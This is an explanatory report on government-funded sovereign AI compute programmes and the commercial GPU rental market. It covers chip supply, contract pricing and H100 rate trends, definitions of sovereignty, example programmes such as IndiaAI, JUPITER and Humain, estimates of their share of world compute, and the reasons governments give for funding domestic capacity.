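# Sovereign AI compute programmes and the global compute market

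## How AI compute is bought, sold and priced

AI compute is the processing capacity used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Almost all of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Many governments now run sovereign compute programmes, meaning that they pay for capacity on their own territory and give much of it away, subsidise it or reserve it for users they choose. These programmes have entered a market that private companies built, in which a handful of firms make the chips and buyers and sellers negotiate most rental prices privately.

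### From chip design to data centre

Nvidia, a US company, designs most of the chips that other firms buy for AI work. These chips are called graphics processing units (GPUs) because they descend from graphics hardware. A chip's generation matters when comparing prices. The A100 dates from 2020, the H100 and H200 belong to the later Hopper generation, and the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300 belong to the newer Blackwell generation. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $89.0 billion in the quarter to 26 July 2026, 117% more than a year earlier, according to the software company IntuitionLabs. AMD sells a competing line, and Google and Amazon design their own chips.

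TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures Nvidia's processors and most rival designs. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory, which IntuitionLabs estimates at 30 to 40% of the cost of building an accelerator, up from under 20% two generations earlier. *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in April 2026 by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity and several kinds of memory among the shortages. New factories take years to build, so higher prices do not quickly end either shortage.

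Server makers then assemble the chips into machines, typically eight GPUs to a server for the H100. Demand at this stage has often far exceeded supply. In June 2026 the chief executive of Baseten, which runs AI models for other businesses, said that a buyer of 1,000 GPUs had to wait 12 to 15 months for them, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA B200 Lease Rates Set to Double* (2026). With waits that long, who gets the chips depends on which orders sellers choose to fill first as well as on price.

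AI chips go into data centres, which need land, electricity, cooling and fast networks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion. Hyperscalers and neoclouds own most of the compute available to rent. Hyperscalers are the very large cloud and internet companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, are younger firms whose main business is renting out GPUs.

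The bottleneck in AI compute has shifted unusually quickly. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, a SemiAnalysis report (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), places it in data centres during 2025, in chip production by early 2026 and in finance by mid-2026.

### The GPU-hour and the three rental segments

Providers usually rent out AI compute by the GPU-hour, the use of one chip for one hour. A team that rents 64 H100s for a week uses 10,752 GPU-hours. The value of a GPU-hour varies, because a GB300 does far more work in an hour than an H100, and the network that joins the chips matters a great deal for large training jobs. A price per GPU-hour means little unless the reader knows the chip and the length of the contract.

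SemiAnalysis sorts rentals into three segments by length. The short-term segment, under three months, includes on-demand rental, which a customer can start and stop at will, and spot rental, which costs less because the provider may take the machine back. Much of this capacity is left over from larger deals, although some providers, including Runpod and Lambda, have made a business of short-term rental.

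Mid-term contracts run from three months to three years or a little more. Start-ups and smaller AI labs use them, as do big buyers who need more compute than they have already booked. SemiAnalysis regards the one-year contract as the most sensitive gauge of shortage because buyers with unmet demand turn to it. By July 2026 one-year contracts had become hard to get. Nishball and colleagues knew of only a few neoclouds that still offered them, and some of those wanted up to 100% of the contract's value in advance.

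The third segment consists of four- and five-year deals, or offtakes, and AI labs dominate it. A single deal may cover 50 or 100 megawatts, which SemiAnalysis equates to roughly 24,000 to 48,000 GB300 chips. These deals make up a very large share of the compute that neoclouds rent out.

A neocloud borrows most of the price of its GPUs, and lenders want to know who will be paying to rent them in year four. If a hyperscaler has promised to pay for the full term whether or not it uses the machines, the lender can rely on the hyperscaler's credit instead of the neocloud's. CoreWeave paid 5.9% on part of a loan that Meta backed in this way, while its own unsecured bonds yielded about 10%. In Nishball and colleagues' model, a rise in borrowing costs about as large as that gap cuts a neocloud's pre-tax margin from 14.8% to 5.4%. Renting by the month to many small customers may bring in more per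 hour, but it is much harder to finance.

Nvidia has started to guarantee some neoclouds a minimum rent for about six years, and it takes a share of whatever they earn above it. In one worked example, a neocloud rents out a GB300 for $6.75 an hour, with a guaranteed minimum of $3.68. Nvidia takes 40% of the difference, or $1.23, and the neocloud keeps $5.52. Nishball and colleagues read this as an attempt to widen Nvidia's customer base beyond a few hyperscalers, which are also building chips to compete with it. The guarantees also influence which neoclouds get financed, which gives Nvidia a second way, besides its order book, to allocate its chips.

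Contract length also has a large effect on price. The same model puts a one-year GB300 rental at $6.75 an hour in its first year and a fixed six-year rental at about $4.00. Sellers expect rents on a chip to fall as better ones arrive, so the six-year price averages an expensive first year with cheaper later ones. Company disclosures show the same pattern. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports yearly revenue of about $40 million per megawatt on contracts of three to six months and $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year ones. At SemiAnalysis' ratio of about 480 GB300s to the megawatt, that is about $9.50 per GB300 per hour on the short contracts and $2.30 to $4.45 on the five-year ones. The conversion is rough because the contracts differ in equipment and in how they count megawatts.

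### Private contracts and posted prices

Most compute volume is rented under privately negotiated contracts of six months or longer. Buyer and seller bargain over cluster size, networking, start date, prepayment and length together, and they have no reason to publish the result. Compute futures, which pay out on an index of future rental prices, might have given outsiders a public figure, but they were not actively traded as of July 2026.

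Outsiders rely on surveys for contract prices. SemiAnalysis polls more than 100 providers and customers every month and publishes the range that contains the middle half of their answers. It checks the result against transaction data, including data from deals it helps arrange. This is probably the best public series on contract prices, though SemiAnalysis also sells price data to investors and introduces buyers to sellers.

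Posted prices are much easier to collect, and they behave differently. A provider of on-demand GPUs usually sets one hourly price and keeps it for months, while utilisation, the share of its machines that customers are using, varies. The provider cuts the price if too many machines stand idle and raises it if they are all busy and look likely to stay busy. A chart of posted prices is therefore flat for long stretches and then jumps.

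A price index can miss a shortage, as happened in early 2026. The monthly table that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s at $2.20 to $3.00 in every month from October 2025 to January 2026, and as "Sold Out" from February. The composite index, an average that relies heavily on prices from cloud providers and marketplaces, barely changed over the same period, going from $2.84 in October to $2.80 in March.

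According to IntuitionLabs, between August and October 2026 Runpod raised its H100 price from $3.29 to $3.99 an hour, and Amazon raised its price for reserved, prepaid H100 capacity from $5.19 to $5.97. In November, *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reported a median posted price of $3.92 for on-demand H100s. The index excludes negotiated contracts, as its author notes, so it misses most of the market by value.

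### The price signal in the H100 rate

A price signal is the information a price gives buyers and sellers about scarcity, which helps them decide whether to use less or build more. The one-year H100 contract is a convenient example because the chip stays the same throughout. These are SemiAnalysis' survey ranges, in dollars per GPU-hour, with the midpoint of each.

| Period | One-year contract | Midpoint | On-demand |
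|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | 3.05 | – |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 2.35 | 3.90 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 1.95 | 2.50–3.00 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 1.70 | 2.20–3.00 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 1.78 | 2.20–3.00 |
| February 2026 | 1.80–2.35 | 2.08 | Sold out |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.35 | Sold out |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | 2.40 | Sold out |

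The rate fell until late 2025, as most people expected for an ageing chip. It then rose 38% in five months, from $1.70 to $2.35, returning to its level of two years earlier.

A start-up that rents eight H100 servers (64 chips) for a year would pay about $953,000 at $1.70 per chip-hour and about $1.32 million at $2.35. If the project is worth $1.1 million to the start-up, it rents at the lower price but not at the higher one, which leaves the machines for someone who values them more. The higher price also brings the servers' owner about $364,000 more a year, which is a reason to keep old chips running and to order new ones.

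SemiAnalysis attributed the rise in compute rental prices in early 2026 to both stronger demand and a slowdown in new supply. The demand came mainly from AI agents that write software and from image and video generation. On the supply side, memory had become so expensive that server makers raised their prices by more than the increase in their memory costs, and some operators then delayed or dropped clusters they had planned.

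The hourly rate also understated the shortage. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 Hopper chips, half the providers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Sellers who could have charged even more also asked for longer commitments and larger prepayments, which the hourly rate does not include.

Other measures cover the period after April, though trackers disagree about price levels and none of these measures is the one-year contract rate. In June, Baseten's suppliers told it to expect the price of its B200 lease to rise by about 94% on renewal in October. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October, up 4.6% in thirty days. Prices for newer chips had risen much faster. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock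 Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing the price tracker Ornn, gives increases since January of 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200.

Rental prices fell in November, at least for Blackwell chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. According to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which summarises that report in Chinese, one executive saw multi-year rates on some of the most advanced chips drop by 30 to 40% within weeks. Another had just signed leases of three to five years at up to 20% below October's average. Those figures come from only two people's deals. More broadly, SemiAnalysis reported in a post of 4 December that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% over November. In April the firm had judged that rents were more likely to keep rising than to fall, which proved right for about half a year.

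Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX both rents out GPUs and hires them, replied to that post. He said blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs, where network speed matters little, were getting cheaper, while large blocks with good networking were getting much more expensive, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. Musk gave no figures and has an interest in the matter. SpaceX had reportedly just cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from around $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, which brought it closer to the bulk rates of Anthropic and Google. The discount for renting in bulk had been shrinking, and large blocks may now be starting to cost more per GPU than small ones.

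### Compute that never gets a price

A large part of the world's AI compute has no rental price because its owners use it themselves. Google and Meta, for example, train their models in their own data centres. Nishball and colleagues note that until recently the hyperscalers paid for most AI construction out of their own cash flow. A company that buys machines with its own money and uses them only for its own work does not have to agree a price with anyone. It may charge one department for using another's chips, but no outside buyer tests that price.

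Companies' use of their own chips still affects the price others pay, because it leaves fewer chips to rent. In the same exchange about Blackwell rents, Musk asked to hire GB300s to run SpaceX's Grok chatbot, so that the company could use all the unrented part of its Colossus 2 data centre for training. Those chips would then no longer be available to outsiders, and SpaceX would compete with outsiders to rent more. AI labs also kept chips off the rental market in early 2026 by renewing their leases on old H100 clusters, which would otherwise have returned to the one-year market, where smaller customers were waiting for them.

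## What counts as a sovereign compute programme

A sovereign compute programme is an effort that a government funds, owns or directs to place AI compute under national jurisdiction or reserve it for national users. Such a programme can range from a few dozen servers at a university to a data-centre campus the size of a town.

The word "sovereign" has no settled meaning in this field. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) calls AI sovereignty "systematically underspecified". Companies have made the term vaguer by using it to sell products, and HAI's survey of these commercial offerings covers Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI.

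The most useful list of projects is *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, updated in August 2026. CNAS counts government-backed AI projects that are explicitly tied to national strategic interests and have material public investment. Of the 185 it found, 59%, or about 109, are infrastructure projects such as data centres, supercomputers and schemes that give users access to compute. The rest build models or datasets. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026) reports 41 new projects in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2024. Projects now span 67 countries, though two in five of those countries back only one.

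Unlike CNAS's definition, the one used here leaves out models and datasets. It is slightly wider in one respect, because it includes compute that a government directs without paying much for it, such as a cluster it tells a state-owned telecoms company to build.

### Data sovereignty and sovereign cloud

Governments cared where data was stored long before they cared where GPUs were located. Early talk of digital sovereignty was partly about a state's power over data moving within and across its borders, according to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026). Many countries now have data localisation laws, which require companies to store certain data inside the country. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, point out that such laws do not stop foreign companies from managing or reading the data. They reserve the term data sovereignty for full legal and practical control of data,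 including control of the systems that store and process it.

Sovereign cloud is a service in which a provider promises to run a customer's work in a given place and to limit who can access it. Ordinary commercial products now offer much of this as a setting. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI while it is running, describes how Amazon, Google and Anthropic let customers confine processing to chosen regions. Anthropic's setting offered only the United States or the whole world.

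How much such a promise protects data depends partly on the provider's nationality. The US CLOUD Act compels American providers to disclose data in their control wherever they store it, and China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese firms to cooperate with state intelligence work abroad, as Tech Policy Press explains. A hospital in Lyon that keeps its records on an American company's servers in Paris complies with a localisation rule, but an American court could still order the company to disclose them.

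Neither policy necessarily adds GPUs to the country. The hospital could move its records to a French provider without changing how much AI compute France has. A government can also pay for a large cluster and let researchers train models on it with data from anywhere.

Public purchasing is a borderline case. In April 2026 the European Commission awarded a €180 million sovereign-cloud tender to four groups of European providers, according to Shanaka Anslem Perera's *The Sovereign AI Stack*. This is best read as an institution buying computing services for its own offices. It would count as a sovereign compute programme if the contract paid for AI capacity that was also available to other European users.

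### Territory, owner and chips

Paying for compute does not guarantee control over it. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu) distinguishes three levels of sovereignty: how much AI compute a country has on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the vendors whose chips do the computing. A country can do well on one level and badly on another, and which level matters most depends on what its government wants.

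Territory matters because a state can enforce its laws most easily on machines inside its borders. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, a 2024 paper by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, mapped compute by territory. It used the websites and customer interfaces of six very large cloud companies to list their cloud regions, which are clusters of linked data centres that a customer can choose to use. In October 2023 the researchers found 187 regions, of which 101 offered GPUs, in 30 countries. The OECD has since published a version of the method as a way to measure national compute. Their later census covered nine providers with about 70% of the world market and found 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips, in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Brazil was the only South American country on the list and South Africa the only African one.

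The ownership test, which requires data centres on a country's own soil run by domestic companies, leaves only the United States, China and a handful of European countries. The chip level is harder to pass, since Nvidia supplies most of the hardware in the census. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its *Geopolitics of AI* series that Huawei, the main alternative to American designs, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign compute project outside China that avoids American technology in the near term. Even the United States passes the chip level only because the test is based on the vendor's nationality and does not count TSMC's part in making the chips.

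The three levels are a good set of questions, but the census behind them is a weak measure of the amount of compute. It counts a region with a few hundred old GPUs the same as one with a hundred thousand new ones, and the cloud companies would not tell the researchers how many chips each region held. The census also covers only public cloud, meaning services that any customer can rent. It omits scientific supercomputers and companies' private clusters, which Lehdonvirta and colleagues list as two other large sources of compute, so it misses most of the machines that governments have paid for.

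Another problem with the ownership level is that a data centre's owner and operator may be different. Abu Dhabi's government sponsors a "sovereign AI cloud" with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, but Oracle, an American company, runs it. Under laws such as the CLOUD Act, who controls the data matters more than who owns the building, so the operator's nationality is often more useful to check.

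These results suggest treating sovereignty as a matter of degree. Singh and Sengupta describe it as a continuum, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a state may seek control of some layers while depending on foreign suppliers for others. A project qualifies as a sovereign compute programme based on what the government does, and the resulting compute can be more or less sovereign depending on the three levels.

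### Kinds of programme

The oldest kind is the public research machine, which a government builds or pays for so that scientists can use it. The US version is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation began as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot has mostly shared out time and services from agencies, universities and companies, so it has no GPU count of its own to compare with other programmes. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that it supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the foundation awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The centre is still working out how the permanent resource will run.

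Europe's counterpart is EuroHPC, a joint body through which the European Union and its member states share the cost of supercomputers. Its largest AI machine is JUPITER in Jülich, Germany, which opened in 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly equal to an H100. EuroHPC also backs "AI Factories", which offer companies and researchers computing time and help from support staff. One of them, 1HealthAI in Galicia, has a budget of $97.1 million and was still in development when CNAS last updated its index.

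Most public research machines are far smaller than JUPITER. France's Adastra2 added 112 AMD chips to a national supercomputer for €25 million. The University of Cape Town has an infrastructure grant worth about $4.2 million and expects about 100 users in its first year.

India chose to rent compute through the IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of about 10,000 crore rupees ($1.14 billion). Private cloud companies own the GPUs, and the government pays part of the bill for approved users. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives a 2025 figure of 34,381 GPUs across 14 providers, and the government has since put the total above 38,000. The pool mixes many types of chip, some much weaker than an H100. A rental pool grows quickly because the state does not have to build anything, but the state also owns nothing when the contracts end. India has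 11 projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country, and it added four infrastructure programmes in the first half of 2026.

The United Kingdom offers British AI companies both venture investment and access to compute. Its Sovereign AI Unit has £500 million to support them, but much of that will buy shares in companies, so the sum is not a compute budget. The UK also has public research machines, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 GH200 chips.

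In the Gulf, governments own or hold shares in companies that sell compute. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns Humain, which has a partnership with Nvidia for up to 500 megawatts of capacity and several hundred thousand GPUs over five years. The first phase is 18,000 GB300 chips. Abu Dhabi's G42 is less plainly a state company. The UAE's national security adviser chairs it, and its shareholders include the state investor Mubadala, but also Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake. G42 is building a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. There, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others are developing Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster whose first 200 megawatts were due in 2026.

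The last kind is the large pledge, where a government names a target and expects private money to meet much of it. Canada has a C$2 billion sovereign compute strategy, according to the security company TrendAI, and has pledged 500 megawatts of domestic capacity. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. The gigafactories remain plans. The €109 billion that France announced at a summit in February 2025 combines public and private pledges.

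The budgets would cover only part of these pledges, which depend on private investors for the rest. At Jensen Huang's figure of about $50 billion per gigawatt, Canada's 500 megawatts would cost $25 billion. Its C$2 billion, about US$1.4 billion, would pay for less than 30 megawatts. A gigafactory with 100,000 GB300s would draw a little over 200 megawatts and cost about $10 billion. Five would cost some $50 billion, about twice the European fund.

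### Hard cases

The most common source of doubt is a foreign company's cluster on national soil. If Microsoft builds a data centre in Sweden with its own money and rents it to anyone, Sweden gains compute on its territory, but the data centre is not a sovereign programme because the government neither funded nor directed it. Public support makes such cases harder to classify. A tax break that any investor can claim is ordinary industrial policy. If the government gets something specific in return, such as a block of GPU-hours for Swedish universities or the right to decide who uses the machines, the arrangement fits the definition even though the operator is foreign.

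Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by value. Among projects that sources described as having AI uses, American companies operated 56% by value and domestic operators 19%. These are first estimates, because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the total value and their sample ends in 2024. Still, they show that counting data centres on national soil overstates how much compute governments control.

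Sovereign programmes also rely on foreign companies. More than three-fifths of the projects in the CNAS index disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partnerships involve an American company. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% in April 2026 to 37% in August.

Humain counts as a sovereign compute programme because Saudi Arabia owns it outright, through a state fund, and created it to build AI capacity in the kingdom. A test of state ownership alone would also include most large technology companies, because Norway's oil fund holds small stakes in them for a return. Humain may still rent out GPUs at market rates, in which case its customers would see it as another neocloud. A programme that sells at cost or above affects the market mainly by adding supply, whereas one that gives compute away also takes some buyers out of the market.

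Stargate in the United States is the opposite case. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced it at the White House in January 2025, with a plan to invest $500 billion over four years. Its site in Abilene, Texas, passes all three levels of the test, because it is on American soil, Oracle runs it and the chips are Nvidia's. The president promoted it as a national project, and federal help with permits and power is valuable. But private investors and lenders provide the money, the government reserves no capacity, and OpenAI decides what to run. Epoch AI's dataset of AI supercomputers classes Abilene as private, and the Abu Dhabi campus, Stargate UAE and Humain as a mix of public and private. That seems right, because if White House promotion were enough, most of the industry would count as sovereign.

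Stargate UAE is harder to classify than either. It is partly a state project because G42 is building the campus, but American companies will use much of the campus. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement gave G42 a fifth of the chips that the UAE could import and American companies the rest. It would be fairer to count only the part that G42 or the government can allocate, since counting all 5 gigawatts as Emirati sovereign compute would exaggerate the UAE's position several times over.

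The table applies the three levels to five projects and adds the source of the money.

| Project | On national soil | Who runs it | Chips | Public money or state owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | Yes | Public research centre | Nvidia | Yes |
| IndiaAI pool | Yes | Private cloud firms, mostly Indian | Mostly American designs | Yes |
| Abu Dhabi sovereign AI cloud | Yes | Oracle | Nvidia | Yes |
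| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Yes | State-owned company | Nvidia and AMD | Yes |
| Stargate Abilene, United States | Yes | Oracle | Nvidia | No |

A government can also fund an AI model without providing the compute. SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a Korean language model, with grants from a state programme, but it bought the H200 GPUs itself and used up to 1,536 of them. CNAS lists the model as a sovereign AI project, although the GPUs are private compute.

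### Announced and operating capacity

Governments have announced far more compute than they have running. Those in the Global South alone announced more than $200 billion in sovereign AI commitments between 2024 and 2026, according to Syed and colleagues. CNAS warns that its own investment totals combine roadmaps, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because the source documents do not separate them consistently. Nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment in those totals is in the UAE and Japan, which probably reflects the size of their announcements more than the number of GPUs they have.

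A programme's listed budget can greatly overstate its spending on compute. CNAS lists the Abu Dhabi sovereign AI cloud with a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Blackwell GPUs, or roughly $885,000 per GPU, which is far more than any GPU costs. The budget equals the 13 billion dirhams that Abu Dhabi set aside for its entire government digital strategy for 2025 to 2027, so it almost certainly pays for much more than the cluster.

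Announced megawatts are also misleading, because they can far exceed what a project builds first. At about 480 GB300s per megawatt, Humain's first 18,000 chips need about 38 megawatts, under 8% of the 500 it announced with Nvidia. The first phase of Stargate UAE is 200 megawatts, or 4% of the planned campus. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the finished campus, which it lists as planned for 2030, would have the equivalent of 20 million H100s, about as much AI compute as chip companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

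Some pledges will be met. India's pool grew from nothing to tens of thousands of GPUs within about a year because the chips belonged to companies that were already buying them. Programmes that need new buildings, power lines and export licences take longer, and their chips may no longer be the newest by the time the programmes open.

### The share of world compute

No public dataset gives governments' share of AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the world's chips among large companies and groups of customers, but it has no group for governments. Its China group consists of companies headquartered there, whoever owns them.

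One way to estimate the total is to add up the programmes whose size is known, in H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's figures imply that a Blackwell chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. The estimate is deliberately generous because it counts every chip in India's mixed pool as a full H100 and assumes that all of Humain's first phase is running.

| Programme | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI pool | about 38,000, mixed types | 38,000 |
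| JUPITER | about 24,000 GH200 | 24,000 |
| Humain, first phase | 18,000 GB300 | 45,000 |
| Abu Dhabi sovereign AI cloud | over 4,000 Blackwell | 10,000 |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 GH200 | 5,000 |
| Total | | 122,000 |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the chips in operation worldwide at the end of 2025 equalled 12 to 16 million H100s. The five programmes amount to between 0.8% and 1% of that. Epoch AI expected the world's stock to double or triple during 2026, which would cut the programmes' share to between 0.25% and 0.5% by now.

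The list leaves out a lot, including the Japanese and South Korean programmes, the other EuroHPC machines and dozens of smaller projects. If everything left out has three times as much compute in total as the five in the table, all sovereign programmes together hold 1 or 2% of the world's operating AI compute. This rough estimate excludes China, where state-owned telecoms companies run large clouds and there is little public information.

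Other evidence limits how large the number can be. CNAS, citing earlier Epoch AI data, places 90% of the computing power for frontier AI in the United States and China, which leaves 10% for all public and private compute elsewhere. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share at roughly 5%, and most of that is commercial. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

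Epoch AI's supercomputer dataset implies a higher non-private share, 20%, since it puts the private sector's share of capacity at 80% in 2025, up from 40% in 2019. The 20% is probably an overestimate, because the dataset covers only known large clusters, and governments publicise their supercomputers while companies often keep quiet about theirs. The trend is more informative than the level. Public capacity grew 1.8-fold a year and private capacity 2.7-fold, and one more year at those rates would reduce the non-private share to about 14%.

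Nvidia's sales imply a sovereign share many times larger than the one estimated above. The company's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in February 2026 that "sovereign AI" had brought in more than $30 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January, or about 14% of Nvidia's total revenue of $215.9 billion. In the quarter to October 2026 sovereign revenue more than tripled, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO*, while total data-centre revenue rose 110% from a year earlier, to $107.6 billion, as Tom's Hardware reported.

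Part of the gap is timing, since a sale comes months before a working cluster, but most of it probably comes from what Nvidia counts as sovereign AI. Nvidia does not publish a definition of the term or report it separately in its accounts. Kress named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as the main sources of its sovereign AI sales. The Netherlands has no state programme on that scale, but Nebius, one of the largest neoclouds, has its headquarters there. Nvidia seems to count commercial clouds that serve a national or regional market, whether or not a government pays. In August 2026 Huang listed sovereign AI beside neoclouds, start-ups and enterprises as buyers outside the hyperscalers (Fortune, 2026), and the boundaries between those groups are unclear. The 14% is better treated as a measure of the market for nationally branded compute than of government programmes.

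Private companies operate on a much larger scale. OpenAI alone had access to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, 14 times the total in the table. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which holds about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. At the maximum, one year's rent would be 13 times the entire budget of the IndiaAI Mission. Epoch AI expected worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026.

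Private companies also pledge more capacity than they have built. NVIDIA (2025) announced a partnership to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of its systems for OpenAI, which had 1.9 gigawatts of total data-centre capacity at the end of that year. However, OpenAI had tripled its capacity in each of the two years up to then, and few government programmes have a similar record to support their plans.

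## Why governments pay for domestic compute

Governments usually give several reasons at once for paying for compute on their own territory. In *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026), the Government of Canada said it had invested to expand domestic capacity, support the country's AI ecosystem, drive economic growth and safeguard Canadian data and intellectual property.

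These aims call for different programmes. Keeping health records under Canadian law requires control over who runs the machines, while helping a university lab that cannot afford GPUs requires money. Christoph (2026) complains in *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* that the word "sovereignty" can justify almost any purchase, and wants finance ministries to ask which national objective a budget serves and how. Most of the reasons governments and their advisers give fall under five arguments.

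### Foreign suppliers could cut access

One argument for domestic compute is that it reduces dependence on foreign suppliers. Businesses and public services increasingly run on cloud computing and AI, and a few foreign companies supply most of it. In its proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the European Commission reports that three companies from outside the EU control over 70% of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Because the large companies answer to foreign governments, a decision abroad could interrupt services in Europe. Supporters of this argument conclude that a country should have enough compute of its own to carry on without them.

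Some customers have already lost access to US cloud services or had to wait for US chips. US export controls on Nvidia chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, according to the Stanford HAI survey *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026). In 2025 Microsoft ended an Israeli military unit's access to a cloud service. About 40% of the government-backed AI model projects that CNAS tracks now train a model from scratch instead of adapting a foreign one, and CNAS attributes the trend to worry about losing foreign providers.

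Domestic data centres remove only part of the risk, because nearly all of them need imported chips. Quartz reported that Saudi Arabia's chip purchases were still waiting for final US approval months after President Trump's visit. But an export ban works slowly on a country that already has its chips. A cloud company can close an account in a day, while installed GPUs keep working after export licences stop. Their owner loses access to the next generation of chips and perhaps the vendor's software support. Newer chips overtake older ones within a few years, so ownership gives a country roughly that long to find another supplier. Ownership gives much less protection if a foreign company operates the cluster, as Oracle does in Abu Dhabi, because that company's home government could order it to stop.

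Christoph objects that governments can get much of this protection more cheaply. A customer with contracts at several cloud companies can leave any one of them if it has tested moving its data and software. Suppliers that cut off customers also tend to lose them to other suppliers. After Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking chemicals in 2019, South Korea found suppliers in Belgium, the United States and Taiwan.

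Using several suppliers offers less protection when they all come from one country. Meinhardt and colleagues note that the closest rivals of the large American companies are also American, so a customer that moves from Amazon to Google is still exposed to US government decisions. Malaysia has spread the risk by hosting data centres of both Amazon and Alibaba, but this means that data stored there may be subject to both American and Chinese law, according to Tech Policy Press.

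Christoph accepts that some domestic capacity is worth a small payment now so that the government can act later, provided it sets a date for renewing or closing that capacity. This supports a reserve large enough for essential services, but not an attempt to match the hyperscalers, because a bigger cluster of imported chips needs more imports to keep it up to date.

### Small buyers lose out

The Government of Canada's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* calls affordable, cutting-edge compute essential for the country's researchers and AI companies. The argument is that these users need modest amounts of compute for short periods, while providers prefer large customers who commit for years. Small users therefore pay more, wait longer or go without, even when their work would benefit many other people. On this view, the state should reserve some capacity for them.

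In TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*, an employee of io.net, which rents out GPUs and so has an interest in the matter, gives the example of a British company that has raised a few million pounds and needs 500 GPUs for eight weeks. That is 672,000 GPU-hours, or about $2.6 million at November's median posted price for an H100. But CoreWeave has raised its minimum contract from one year to three, and 500 GPUs for three years is 13.1 million GPU-hours, nearly 20 times what the company needs. Even a signed contract may not guarantee GPUs on time. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has described a start-up that signed one and then waited another three months because a bigger customer had offered three times the price.

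When the UK government's Sovereign AI Fund offered compute to start-ups, it received over 200 applications in three months, requesting more than 67 million GPU-hours. All 5,448 chips in Isambard-AI would have to run non-stop for about 17 months to supply that. The start-ups would probably buy fewer GPU-hours if they were spending their own money.

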